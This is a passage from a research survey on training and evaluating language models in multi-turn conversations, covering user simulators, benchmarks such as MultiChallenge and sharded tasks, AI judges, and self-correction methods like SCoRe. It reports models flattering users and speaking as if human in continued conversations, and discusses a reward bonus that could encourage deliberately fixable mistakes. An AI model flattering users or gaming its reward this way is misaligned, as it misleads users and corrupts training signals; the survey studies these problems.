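Training against the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but brought no measurable benefit to real users. Suh and colleagues did not replicate CollabLLM directly, because they used a smaller assistant and rewarded whole conversations instead of individual replies. These differences may explain why Wu and colleagues found a benefit and they did not. Still, the result shows that a high score with a simulated user can be almost no evidence that an assistant helps real people.

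Training against the more realistic user simulator also did not significantly change the assistant's numerical accuracy or the correctness of its code on WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations. It did improve the clarity and detail of the assistant's replies.

For learning about errors, the most important question is how simulated users react to them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models simulating users in customer service tasks. The models were too cooperative, and when the assistant made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. They also rated the conversations too highly, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings inflated by 18% of the scale.

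An assistant trained with such simulated users will rarely have to respond to a complaint. A judge who reads the continuation will also see less harm from a mistake than a real user would have suffered. Training simulators on real messages does not fully solve this, since UserLM-8B, which was trained that way, scored 62.0 out of 100 for overall similarity to people in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The best simulator scored 76.0, and people compared with one another scored 92.7.

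*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) has the model draft a reply and predict whether the user will correct it, ask for clarification or accept it. The model can then revise the draft before sending it. Training compares these predictions with a simulated user's responses, including responses to drafts the model discarded. If the simulated user rarely objects to errors, the model will learn to expect acceptance.

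### Learning from the user's next message

Real conversations already show what followed each reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message as feedback, without a judge, a reward model or a simulated user. They calculate how probable each token of the reply was originally and how probable it would have been if the model had known what the user would say next:

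score of a token = ln[P(token, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token, given the conversation)]

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Suppose the assistant gives the total for the chairs as $312 and the user answers, "No, it should be $322." If this message lowers the probability of "312" from 0.6 to 0.03, the score is about −3.0, and training pushes the model strongly away from the wrong total.

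Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its score on difficult mathematics and programming prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5, but fell to 13.4 when it was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead. The smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 even with the selected conversations. The researchers suggest that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret the user's response. The replies in these conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the Qwen models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes.

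The method teaches the model little about mistakes that nobody notices. If the user asks how to split the incorrect $312 bill four ways, the message contains no objection. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated messages produced scores close to zero, occasionally slightly positive. But a follow-up that relies on the wrong total is related to the reply, and it could plausibly make "312" look more likely in hindsight, which would reinforce the error.

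Useful reactions are also scarce. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from real conversations and found that only 1% were positive. Of the neutral ones, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. Developers can select the conversations in which users reacted, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did, but this leaves out most of the errors that users accepted. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that follow-up messages may reward evasive or misleading replies, and that their method alone cannot distinguish harmful from useful feedback.

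## How long conversations are evaluated

Claims about any of these training methods depend on how researchers test the resulting models, and tests of long conversations differ as much as the preference data does. Whether a test can show how a model handles its own mistakes depends mainly on who wrote the assistant's earlier replies and whether the user can react to them.

### Fixed and live dialogues

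In their survey of multi-turn interaction, Li and colleagues separate static tests from interactive ones. In a static test, the researchers fix the conversation in advance, so the model's reply doesn't affect what the user says next. In an interactive test, the next message depends on the model's reply, and the score covers the whole conversation.

The table applies the main designs to the chairs example.

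| Test design | In the chairs example | The model's own slip |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dialogue, scored on the last reply | The test supplies both questions and the $312 reply, and the model writes only the last reply | Absent, because someone else made the slip |
| Live dialogue with a user simulator | The model answers both questions, and another model plays the buyer | Present if the model makes one, though the simulated buyer may not object |
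| One task split across several messages | The buyer reveals the number of chairs, the price and a discount one at a time | Likely if the model answers before it has all the facts |
| Judgement of a whole transcript | A judge reads the finished conversation, with or without a list of criteria | Visible, if the judge notices it |

The last design is a way of scoring, so researchers can combine it with any of the others.

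Correcting the $312 figure in a fixed dialogue shows only that a model can correct someone else's arithmetic, which may be easier than catching its own error. Fixed dialogues are still popular because they are easy to reuse and give every model the same input.

The best-known early test, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn dialogues. Frontier models now score above 9 out of 10 on it, according to *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), so it no longer separates them, but harder tests do. On Multi-IF, which adds instructions over three turns, the best model's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 70.7%.

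### MultiChallenge

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, built a fixed-dialogue test that was hard for every model at the time. It has 273 conversations with an average of five turns, and the model writes only the last reply. The conversations test four abilities:

- following an instruction from the first message throughout the conversation
- using a detail the user mentioned earlier, such as a nut allergy when the user asks for dessert recipes
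- editing the right version of a document after several revisions
- staying consistent with the assistant's earlier replies when the user contradicts them

To draft the conversations, one language model planned how to provoke a failure, another played the user, and one of six models from 2024 played the assistant. People then edited the drafts and kept only those on which at least three of the six models failed. A trained annotator took about 74 minutes to finish a conversation from a draft and 154 minutes to write one from scratch.

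In the original *MultiChallenge* results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 41.4%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, whose newest models date from spring 2026, Muse Spark has 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro 69.2%. Their margins of error overlap, so all three share first place. Oddly, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without extended reasoning but 37.2% with the maximum amount. The lower score could reflect a technical fault as easily as a real weakness.

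The old and new scores are not strictly comparable because Scale AI revised 54 of the tasks and changed the AI judge, as Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update*. They found that models had improved most at following early instructions and recalling details. Editing earlier versions remained the hardest task, with a best score of 57.5%, and consistency with earlier replies also improved little.

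The consistency questions come closest to testing how a model handles its own statements, but they assume that the earlier reply was right. In one, the assistant has told the user to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi, and the user later suggests that the only step left is to choose a book. The model passes if it stands by the earlier instructions. If those instructions had been wrong, the same response would have failed to correct an error. A high score therefore shows that a model resists one kind of sycophancy, but it does not show that the model can tell when it should change its answer.

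### Comparing a model with itself

A model can score low in dialogue simply because the questions were hard. *TurnWise*, from March 2026, addresses this by asking each model the same question twice, once at the end of a conversation and once on its own. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, then picks the better reply.

The questions come from AlpacaEval, a single-prompt test. For each one, the researchers generated related earlier questions, up to eight user turns in all, and GPT-4 wrote the assistant's earlier replies. Every user message makes sense by itself, so a model could ignore the conversation and still answer the last question fully.

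The first score is the model's length-corrected win rate in dialogue against GPT-4's reply to the single prompt. The second is the model's win rate in dialogue against its own reply to the single prompt, where 50% means the conversation made no difference and anything lower means the model did worse in dialogue.

| Model | In dialogue, against GPT-4 | Single prompt, against GPT-4 | In dialogue, against its own single-prompt reply |
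|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5 | 88.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67.7 | 69.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 48.9 | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 36.8 | 42.2 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 16.3 | 40.2 |

Only Qwen 3 8B did better in dialogue than alone. GPT-5 Chat and Llama 3.1 8B have the same score against themselves, although one is far stronger, so this score seems to measure something other than general ability. But the score is not corrected for length, so a model that answers more briefly in the middle of a conversation could lose to its own longer reply even if users would prefer the shorter one.

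The design deliberately leaves out the model's own mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, and because each question is self-contained, an error in those replies should rarely affect the answer. When the researchers replaced them with weaker replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores of the Olmo models they had trained changed by at most about two points, and the ranking of models generally stayed the same.

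### Adding conversations to the preference data

*TurnWise* also tested whether multi-turn training data closes the gap. The researchers took single prompts from Olmo 3's training data and placed generated questions before each one, either paraphrases of it or related queries. They mixed these conversations with others in which a language model played both user and assistant. They then trained Olmo 3 7B with DPO on its usual preference data plus pairs of replies to the new conversations.

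In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions and MMLU tests knowledge, both with single prompts.

| Added to the preference data | Dialogue, against itself | Dialogue, against GPT-4 | Single prompt, against GPT-4 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| 10,000 conversations, cut to one user turn | 38.9 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 83.4 | 68.0 |
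| 10,000 conversations, uncut | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| 20,000 conversations, uncut | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Adding 20,000 conversations raised the model's score against itself from 35.0 to 44.2 and barely changed its results on single prompts. Training the model to imitate 10,000 of the generated conversations, instead of learning from preferences, raised the score more, from 30.1 to 42.9, but lowered IFEval from 81.3 to 76.7 and MMLU from 66.7 to 61.4.

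The second row complicates the case for multi-turn data. Cutting the 10,000 conversations to a single exchange still produced about two-thirds of the gain when the model was tested against itself, and nearly the same score in dialogue against GPT-4. At that size, much of the benefit seems to come from extra chat data of any kind. The 20,000 conversations did much better, but the researchers did not test a shortened version of that set. Every score comes from a single run.

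This training is also unlikely to teach a model to correct itself. The generators wrote most of the user messages without seeing the assistant's replies, so those messages cannot point out errors in them. In the conversations where a model played both parts, the user amended an instruction, asked for clarification or built on the answer, all of which a user can do when the assistant has made no mistake.

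### One task split across several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which models often make mistakes early on. They took 600 instructions from existing single-prompt tests of programming, databases, tool use, arithmetic, describing tables and summarizing documents. They split each instruction into pieces called shards, and a simulated user revealed at most one shard per message.

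In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long a boy needs to make his snowballs, and later adds that he makes 20 an hour and wants 60. A model that responds at this point will answer three hours. Only then does the user mention that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the right answer five hours. The early answer was reasonable given the information available, but the model now has to abandon it.

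The researchers compared three conditions: the original instruction in one message ("full"), all the shards as a list in one message ("concat"), and one shard at a time ("sharded"). They ran each condition ten times per instruction on 15 models, for over 200,000 conversations in total. Performance fell by an average of 39% from full to sharded, and every model got worse. In the concat condition, models kept 95.1% of their score from the full condition, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

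They also separated ability from consistency. For ten runs of the same instruction,

aptitude = the 90th-percentile score

unreliability = the 90th-percentile score − the 10th-percentile score

Aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112% when instructions were sharded instead of given in full. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly become less reliable, not less able. That conclusion depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are measured, because answers in four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs when given a single prompt but in only six when the prompt is sharded, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

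The drop appeared even when Laban and colleagues split instructions into just two messages. Minimizing the models' randomness helped little in sharded conversations, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. The researchers attribute the failures to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions, writing long replies, and then relying too heavily on their own wrong answers.

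Two other conditions repeat the user's information. In "recap", a final message restates every shard. In "snowball", each message repeats all the shards so far. The table covers the four tasks whose answers are scored as right or wrong.

| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

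Concat and recap both end with a message that contains every requirement. In recap, this message follows a conversation that includes the model's own failed attempts, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than in concat. Restating the task is evidently not enough to make a model start over.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, that each conversation ends as soon as the model gives a correct answer and is scored on its best attempt. This favours the sharded condition, because a single prompt allows only one attempt. It also means that the test can't measure whether a model would give up a right answer under pressure.

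### Whether newer models still get lost

The ICLR award committee gave the paper one of two outstanding paper awards. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues write in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (2026) that there had been concerns about the paper's use of dated models, but the committee considered the conclusions still relevant to current ones. The committee also stressed that models are trained mostly on plain text or single-turn data but used in multi-turn conversations.

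Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, as The Decoder reports in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The largest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation. They point out that the simulated users are passive and never correct a wrong assumption, so the model can take the next fragment of information as a sign that its assumption was right. They also argue that answering early is a rational result of training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive replies. That argument fits the bias against clarifying questions that double-turn preferences were designed to correct.

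Their further claim, that larger models and better training cannot close the gap, is less convincing. They reason that the user's messages leave out information the model needs. But in this test the model has all the information by the last message, and the same pieces are enough when the concat condition presents them together. Better training has also raised accuracy on sharded tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer until the final message and then answer as it would a single prompt, and its accuracy rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

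Neither remedy involves correcting a mistake. The model in *Found in Conversation* learns to avoid premature answers. Liu and colleagues add a second model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete instruction for the assistant to answer. The final answer may be right, but the assistant never sees its earlier reply, so it can't tell the user that the reply was wrong.

### What the model's own replies contribute

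A model could do badly on sharded tasks because its own wrong answers mislead it, or because the user's information is scattered across messages. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) edited finished conversations to separate these two causes. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model rewrite its last reply. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

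Removing the model's own replies from 2,973 conversations raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The replies therefore do some harm overall, but removing them also removes useful work, so the average combines gains and losses. On a smaller set of conversations, replacing each reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original reply's length raised them by 0.068, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversation.

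Li and colleagues next replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with a single prompt. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. This figure alone is weak evidence, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation. If rerunning a conversation unchanged improved the result 15% of the time, six attempts would produce at least one improvement in 62% of conversations. They therefore also reran some of the Qwen3-14B conversations without edits, and editing helped more than rerunning.

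So one bad reply can spoil a conversation that the model could otherwise have completed. But the user's messages stayed the same in every rerun, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the user had objected to the bad reply.

### How far judges agree about long dialogues

Many of these tests, and much of the training described earlier, rely on AI judges. Li and colleagues note in their survey that strong AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench's two-turn dialogues. The same agreement can't be assumed for longer conversations with a hidden difficulty.

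Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first gave AI judges the whole MultiChallenge conversation, the new reply and general criteria for passing. The judges agreed with human raters on only about 37% of replies. The raters had passed about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. For agreement to be as low as 37%, the AI judges must have passed at least half of the replies that the raters failed.

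The researchers then had people write one yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. An AI judge answered each question from the last reply alone, and agreement rose to about 94%. Gupta and Siegel report a further gain of more than five percentage points with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Added to 94%, that would mean nearly perfect agreement, so they probably measured the gain on a different basis.

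The judge did well when a person had found the difficulty and told it what to check. For the chairs, someone would have to write a question such as "Does the reply say that the earlier total was wrong?" An AI judge that compares two whole conversations usually has only general criteria, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did when Li and colleagues tested MUSIC. The 37% figure comes from judges based on GPT-4o and Claude, which were tested on conversations chosen because they were hard for models, so current judges would probably do better.

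Human experts can also struggle to evaluate long conversations. For *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, clinicians labelled conversations turn by turn and also used a rubric to label the last reply. Their agreement was moderate on the last reply (a kappa of 0.64) but barely above chance on individual turns of the same conversations (about 0.03). The researchers withdrew their analysis of how replies worsened from turn to turn because the labels could not support it. Turn-level rewards in training are also hard to check if experts cannot agree on which turns were good.

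### Safeguards over many turns

The models tested in *DistressBench* scored 0.742 on single-turn tasks and 0.685 on multi-turn tasks, in which they continued a conversation that included their own earlier messages. The researchers caution that the multi-turn tasks may be harder or have stricter rubrics, so the gap does not prove that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

The scoring rule also affects how models compare. When the researchers gave credit for good advice anywhere in the conversation instead of only in the last reply, scores rose by different amounts for different models. Under this rule, an assistant could get full credit for sound advice that it later contradicted.

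*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks for undesirable behaviour such as flattery and speaking as if the assistant were human. At each turn of a real conversation, 16 models received the conversation so far and wrote the next reply, which Claude Opus 4.6 judged. Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 20.1% of checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 24.0%. Grok 4.7 had at least one violation in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of replies to opening messages. Some increase is inevitable, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail.

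The changes in ranking are more informative, since every model had the same extra chances. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in continued conversations, mainly because they flattered users and spoke as if human far more often. Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from fourth to fifth. A developer that tested only opening messages would have missed the problem in the two older models. But the test still uses a recorded prefix, so a model's flattery at one turn can't lead to more at the next.

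A live test can capture that kind of build-up. *One Battle After Another* (2026) introduces EvolIF, which keeps adding and changing instructions and ends the conversation only when the simulated user runs out of patience. GPT-5 had the highest stability score, at 66.4%, and the differences between models grew as the conversations went on. Models were also poor at recovering after a failure.

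## Whether models notice and correct their own mistakes

A model may fail to correct its own mistake because it can't find the right answer, or because it never checks, even though it could find it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply. Other researchers have tried to train models to correct themselves, using supervised fine-tuning on written corrections or reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. None of the main experiments trains on preference comparisons, so their results apply only indirectly to RLHF.

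### The same mistake in two places

In one version of Tsui's test, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model can evidently do the sum, because it tells the user that the answer is 2, but it ends its own reply without correcting the same error.

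Tsui counts a mistake as corrected if the model still reaches the right final answer, and calculates

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the fraction by which its correction rate falls when the mistakes are its own rather than the user's. If it corrects 80% of the user's mistakes but only 20% of the same mistakes when they are its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. A blind spot of zero means it corrects both equally often. Because the measure is relative, a model that corrects 8% and 2% also has a blind spot of 75%.

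The test has three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models actually made. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own reply | Own reply, with "Wait" added after the error |
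|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models could have corrected most of these mistakes but did not. The blind spot also appeared in a closed model, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), where it averaged 41.4%.

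The two versions differ in who made the mistake and in whether a new turn begins after it. The model has to respond when the mistake is the user's, but it can stop after making its own. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these two factors. In the chairs example, the assistant gives the wrong total, and the user's question about splitting the bill then starts a new turn. The test does not cover this combination, so the blind spot for mistakes in earlier turns could be quite different.

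Other evidence suggests that a text's source matters by itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated text higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. They were rating quality, though, not looking for errors.

Tsui also compared the activations of two small models in the two versions of the test. Subtracting the average difference from Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it processed its own error raised its accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This suggests that the model's representation of who is speaking helps determine whether it corrects a mistake. The word "Wait" barely changed the activations in this direction, so it probably works in another way.

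### Corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the data that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in several datasets. In OpenAssistant, UltraFeedback and two other ordinary datasets, the median example contained none, and the 95th percentile was one. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

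OpenAssistant consists of multi-turn dialogues, so extra turns alone do not supply these phrases. However, Tsui's list does not include "sorry" or "I made a mistake", which an assistant would be likely to use when correcting an earlier reply. The count is therefore better evidence that the datasets lack corrections within a reply than that they lack corrections across turns.

To test the explanation, Tsui used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate 5,306 examples of step-by-step reasoning that included corrections. The model's average blind spot fell by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics.

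Part of that drop comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user, which lowers the blind spot under this formula. On the school problems, the share of its own mistakes that the model corrected rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but the share of the user's mistakes that it corrected fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The reported blind spot fell from 97.1% to 34.7%. It would have fallen to 44.3% if the model had stayed as good at correcting the user, so most of the improvement is real.

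Tsui also suggests that human preferences contribute to the blind spot, because people favour polished replies over replies that contain a mistake and its correction. This is plausible, and the preference is often reasonable, since a reply that was right from the start is usually better. But Tsui changed only the supervised data, so the experiment does not show how much preferences contribute.

### A rival explanation

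In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu offered a mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They trace a small disturbance through a model's hidden state, the numbers that carry information from one step of writing to the next. A matrix describes how each step changes the disturbance, and the product of these matrices gives the total change. If the product's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1, the disturbance fades. If it is 1 or more, the disturbance persists or grows, and Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the model then cannot detect the error.

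The theory has trouble explaining Tsui's result. It treats a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance in the hidden state, but Tsui inserted both errors as fixed text. Petrova and Vejsiu also argue that a word like "Wait" works if its effect on the hidden state, κ, is large enough:

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so almost any word should work in exactly the cases where the blind spot is supposed to occur. The proof also derives the opposite inequality, κ < (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ), before asserting this one.

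The reported results are also inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four text models before any correction, the same as Tsui's average for 14 different models. But their figures for the four individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%.

Their account only partly conflicts with Tsui's, because they also hold that supervised training on error-free examples makes the blind spot worse and that reinforcement learning reduces it. Training data would then affect the blind spot through amplified errors. Tsui's explanation has better support because changing the training data did change the blind spot.

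### Mistakes that models really make

All these blind spots involve errors that a researcher inserted. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they could have caught that share earlier but didn't. Changing the apparent source was not enough for the other 90% or so, perhaps because the models lacked the knowledge to correct them.

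*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their mistakes at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It proposes that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so their remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to correct inserted mistakes can also correct its own. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the examples, they inserted one to four false steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They masked the false steps during training.

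The models learned to spot inserted errors but were much worse at spotting natural ones, which came from versions of the same models trained only on correct examples. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the inserted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while Qwen2.5 recognized 100% and 78%. But Qwen2.5 corrected only 40% of the natural multiplication errors, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. When a model flagged a mistake but didn't fix it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

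Wu, Kapur and colleagues generated 10,000 false steps for each natural multiplication error they examined, and in over 95% of cases the exact error was among them, so unrealistic errors are not the explanation. They suggest that the context that leads a model to make an error also makes the error look right, while the same wrong number inserted elsewhere is easier to spot. This difference in context is a form of covariate shift, and it arises even when the list of possible errors is almost complete.

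Tsui tested the fine-tuned Llama model only on inserted errors, so the 76% reduction may not carry over to natural ones. The experiments also differ in their examples. Tsui's were full solutions written by a reasoning model, while those of Wu, Kapur and colleagues used one fixed phrase and an answer supplied by a program.

### Training a model on its own first attempts

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, which trains a model on its own current mistakes. The model answers a problem, then is told that there might be an error and asked to correct any it finds. This instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. A program checks both answers during training, but the model is never shown the results.

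Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised training. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash make two attempts at each of many mathematics problems. One method, STaR, trained the model on cases where it had corrected a wrong answer. Another, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with correct ones to make artificial corrections. The table compares these methods with SCoRe on 500 problems.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
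|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Supervised training failed for two reasons. The first was distribution shift. As training went on, the Pair-SFT model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model but worse at correcting its own. The second was that the model learned to make few or no edits. When Kumar and colleagues added examples in which both attempts were correct, the model scored 55.0% on each attempt and corrected none of its wrong answers.

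Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift, because the model practises on its current mistakes, but it does not stop the model from leaving its answers alone. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning led to this behaviour. SCoRe discourages it in two stages:

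1. The model earns a reward only for its second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore goes on making its usual mistakes and can earn more only by correcting them.
2. The model earns a reward for both attempts, plus a bonus for improvement.

If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward in the second stage, leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is

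r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

The constant α sets the size of the bonus and should ideally be above 1. The table uses 2 as an example.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward without the bonus | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus strongly discourages the model from abandoning a right answer, but it also gives a higher reward to a wrong answer followed by a correction than to two right answers. If training credited the first attempt with the bonus, it could encourage mistakes that are easy to fix. There was little sign of this, as first-attempt accuracy in mathematics was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

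Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction in mathematics by 15.6 percentage points. The original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points on the second attempt, while SCoRe's rose by 4.4. Most of the improvement came from no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. Of the 500 problems, SCoRe changed 29 from wrong to right on the second attempt, compared with 27 for Pair-SFT. SCoRe's first answer was wrong on 200 problems, so it left about 85% of those mistakes uncorrected.

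The results for programming were stronger. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, SCoRe's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. Pair-SFT did almost as well as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2 (59.8% against 60.6%). But when the models had to correct their own programs, Pair-SFT's accuracy fell by 1.8 points on the second attempt, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2.

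Kumar and colleagues also trained a model with single-turn reinforcement learning. Its first attempts at mathematics problems were the best, at 61.8% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 59.4% when it was asked to look for an error. Single-turn training improved the model's answers without teaching it to review them. Removing either the first stage or the bonus from SCoRe roughly halved the gain from first to second attempt, though differences of about two points on 500 problems could partly be due to chance.

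SCoRe's instruction also tells the model to look for a mistake. A user who asks how to split the bill gives no such hint, and Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the model would revisit an earlier answer without being prompted. The reward also did not depend on whether the model acknowledged its mistake.

### Telling a model to try again

In July 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues reported in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* that single-turn reinforcement learning can make a model worse at revising its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on competition-style mathematics with rewards based on automatic answer checks, then told it to try again whenever it was wrong. On about 70% of the problems it failed to solve within five turns, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

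Liu, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in published models. After reinforcement learning, fewer answers differed from a model's earlier attempts. The share fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with one algorithm, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with another.

Their explanation is that this training concentrates probability on a few answers. The chance that two independent attempts give the same answer is the sum of the squares of each answer's probability. If one answer has a probability of 90% and another 10%, that chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A model that ignored the feedback would then give the more likely answer five times in a row 59% of the time.

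Their remedy is to include "try again" in the training. The model keeps answering until it is right or runs out of turns, and the reward for a right answer halves with each turn. A penalty discourages repetition:

penalty = λ × (1 − number of different answers / number of turns)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. If a model answers $312, $312 and then $322, it has given two different answers in three turns, so the penalty is λ/3. If it had given three different answers, there would be no penalty.

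The table shows the success rates within five turns that Liu, Wang and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Both kinds of training used competition-style mathematics.

| Test | No reinforcement learning | Single-turn training | Five-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition-style mathematics | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 68.0% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |

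The improvement on MMLU is weak evidence of better reasoning. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that never repeated an answer would always find the right one within five turns. Eliminating wrong answers helps less in mathematics, where there are many more possible answers.

### Why another team found little benefit

In October 2025, Liu, Song and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. Their multi-turn-trained model did no better than a single-turn model when it had eight turns with feedback, and it did worse without feedback. Despite the title, the feedback in training came from an automatic check, not a person. Neither team used preference data.

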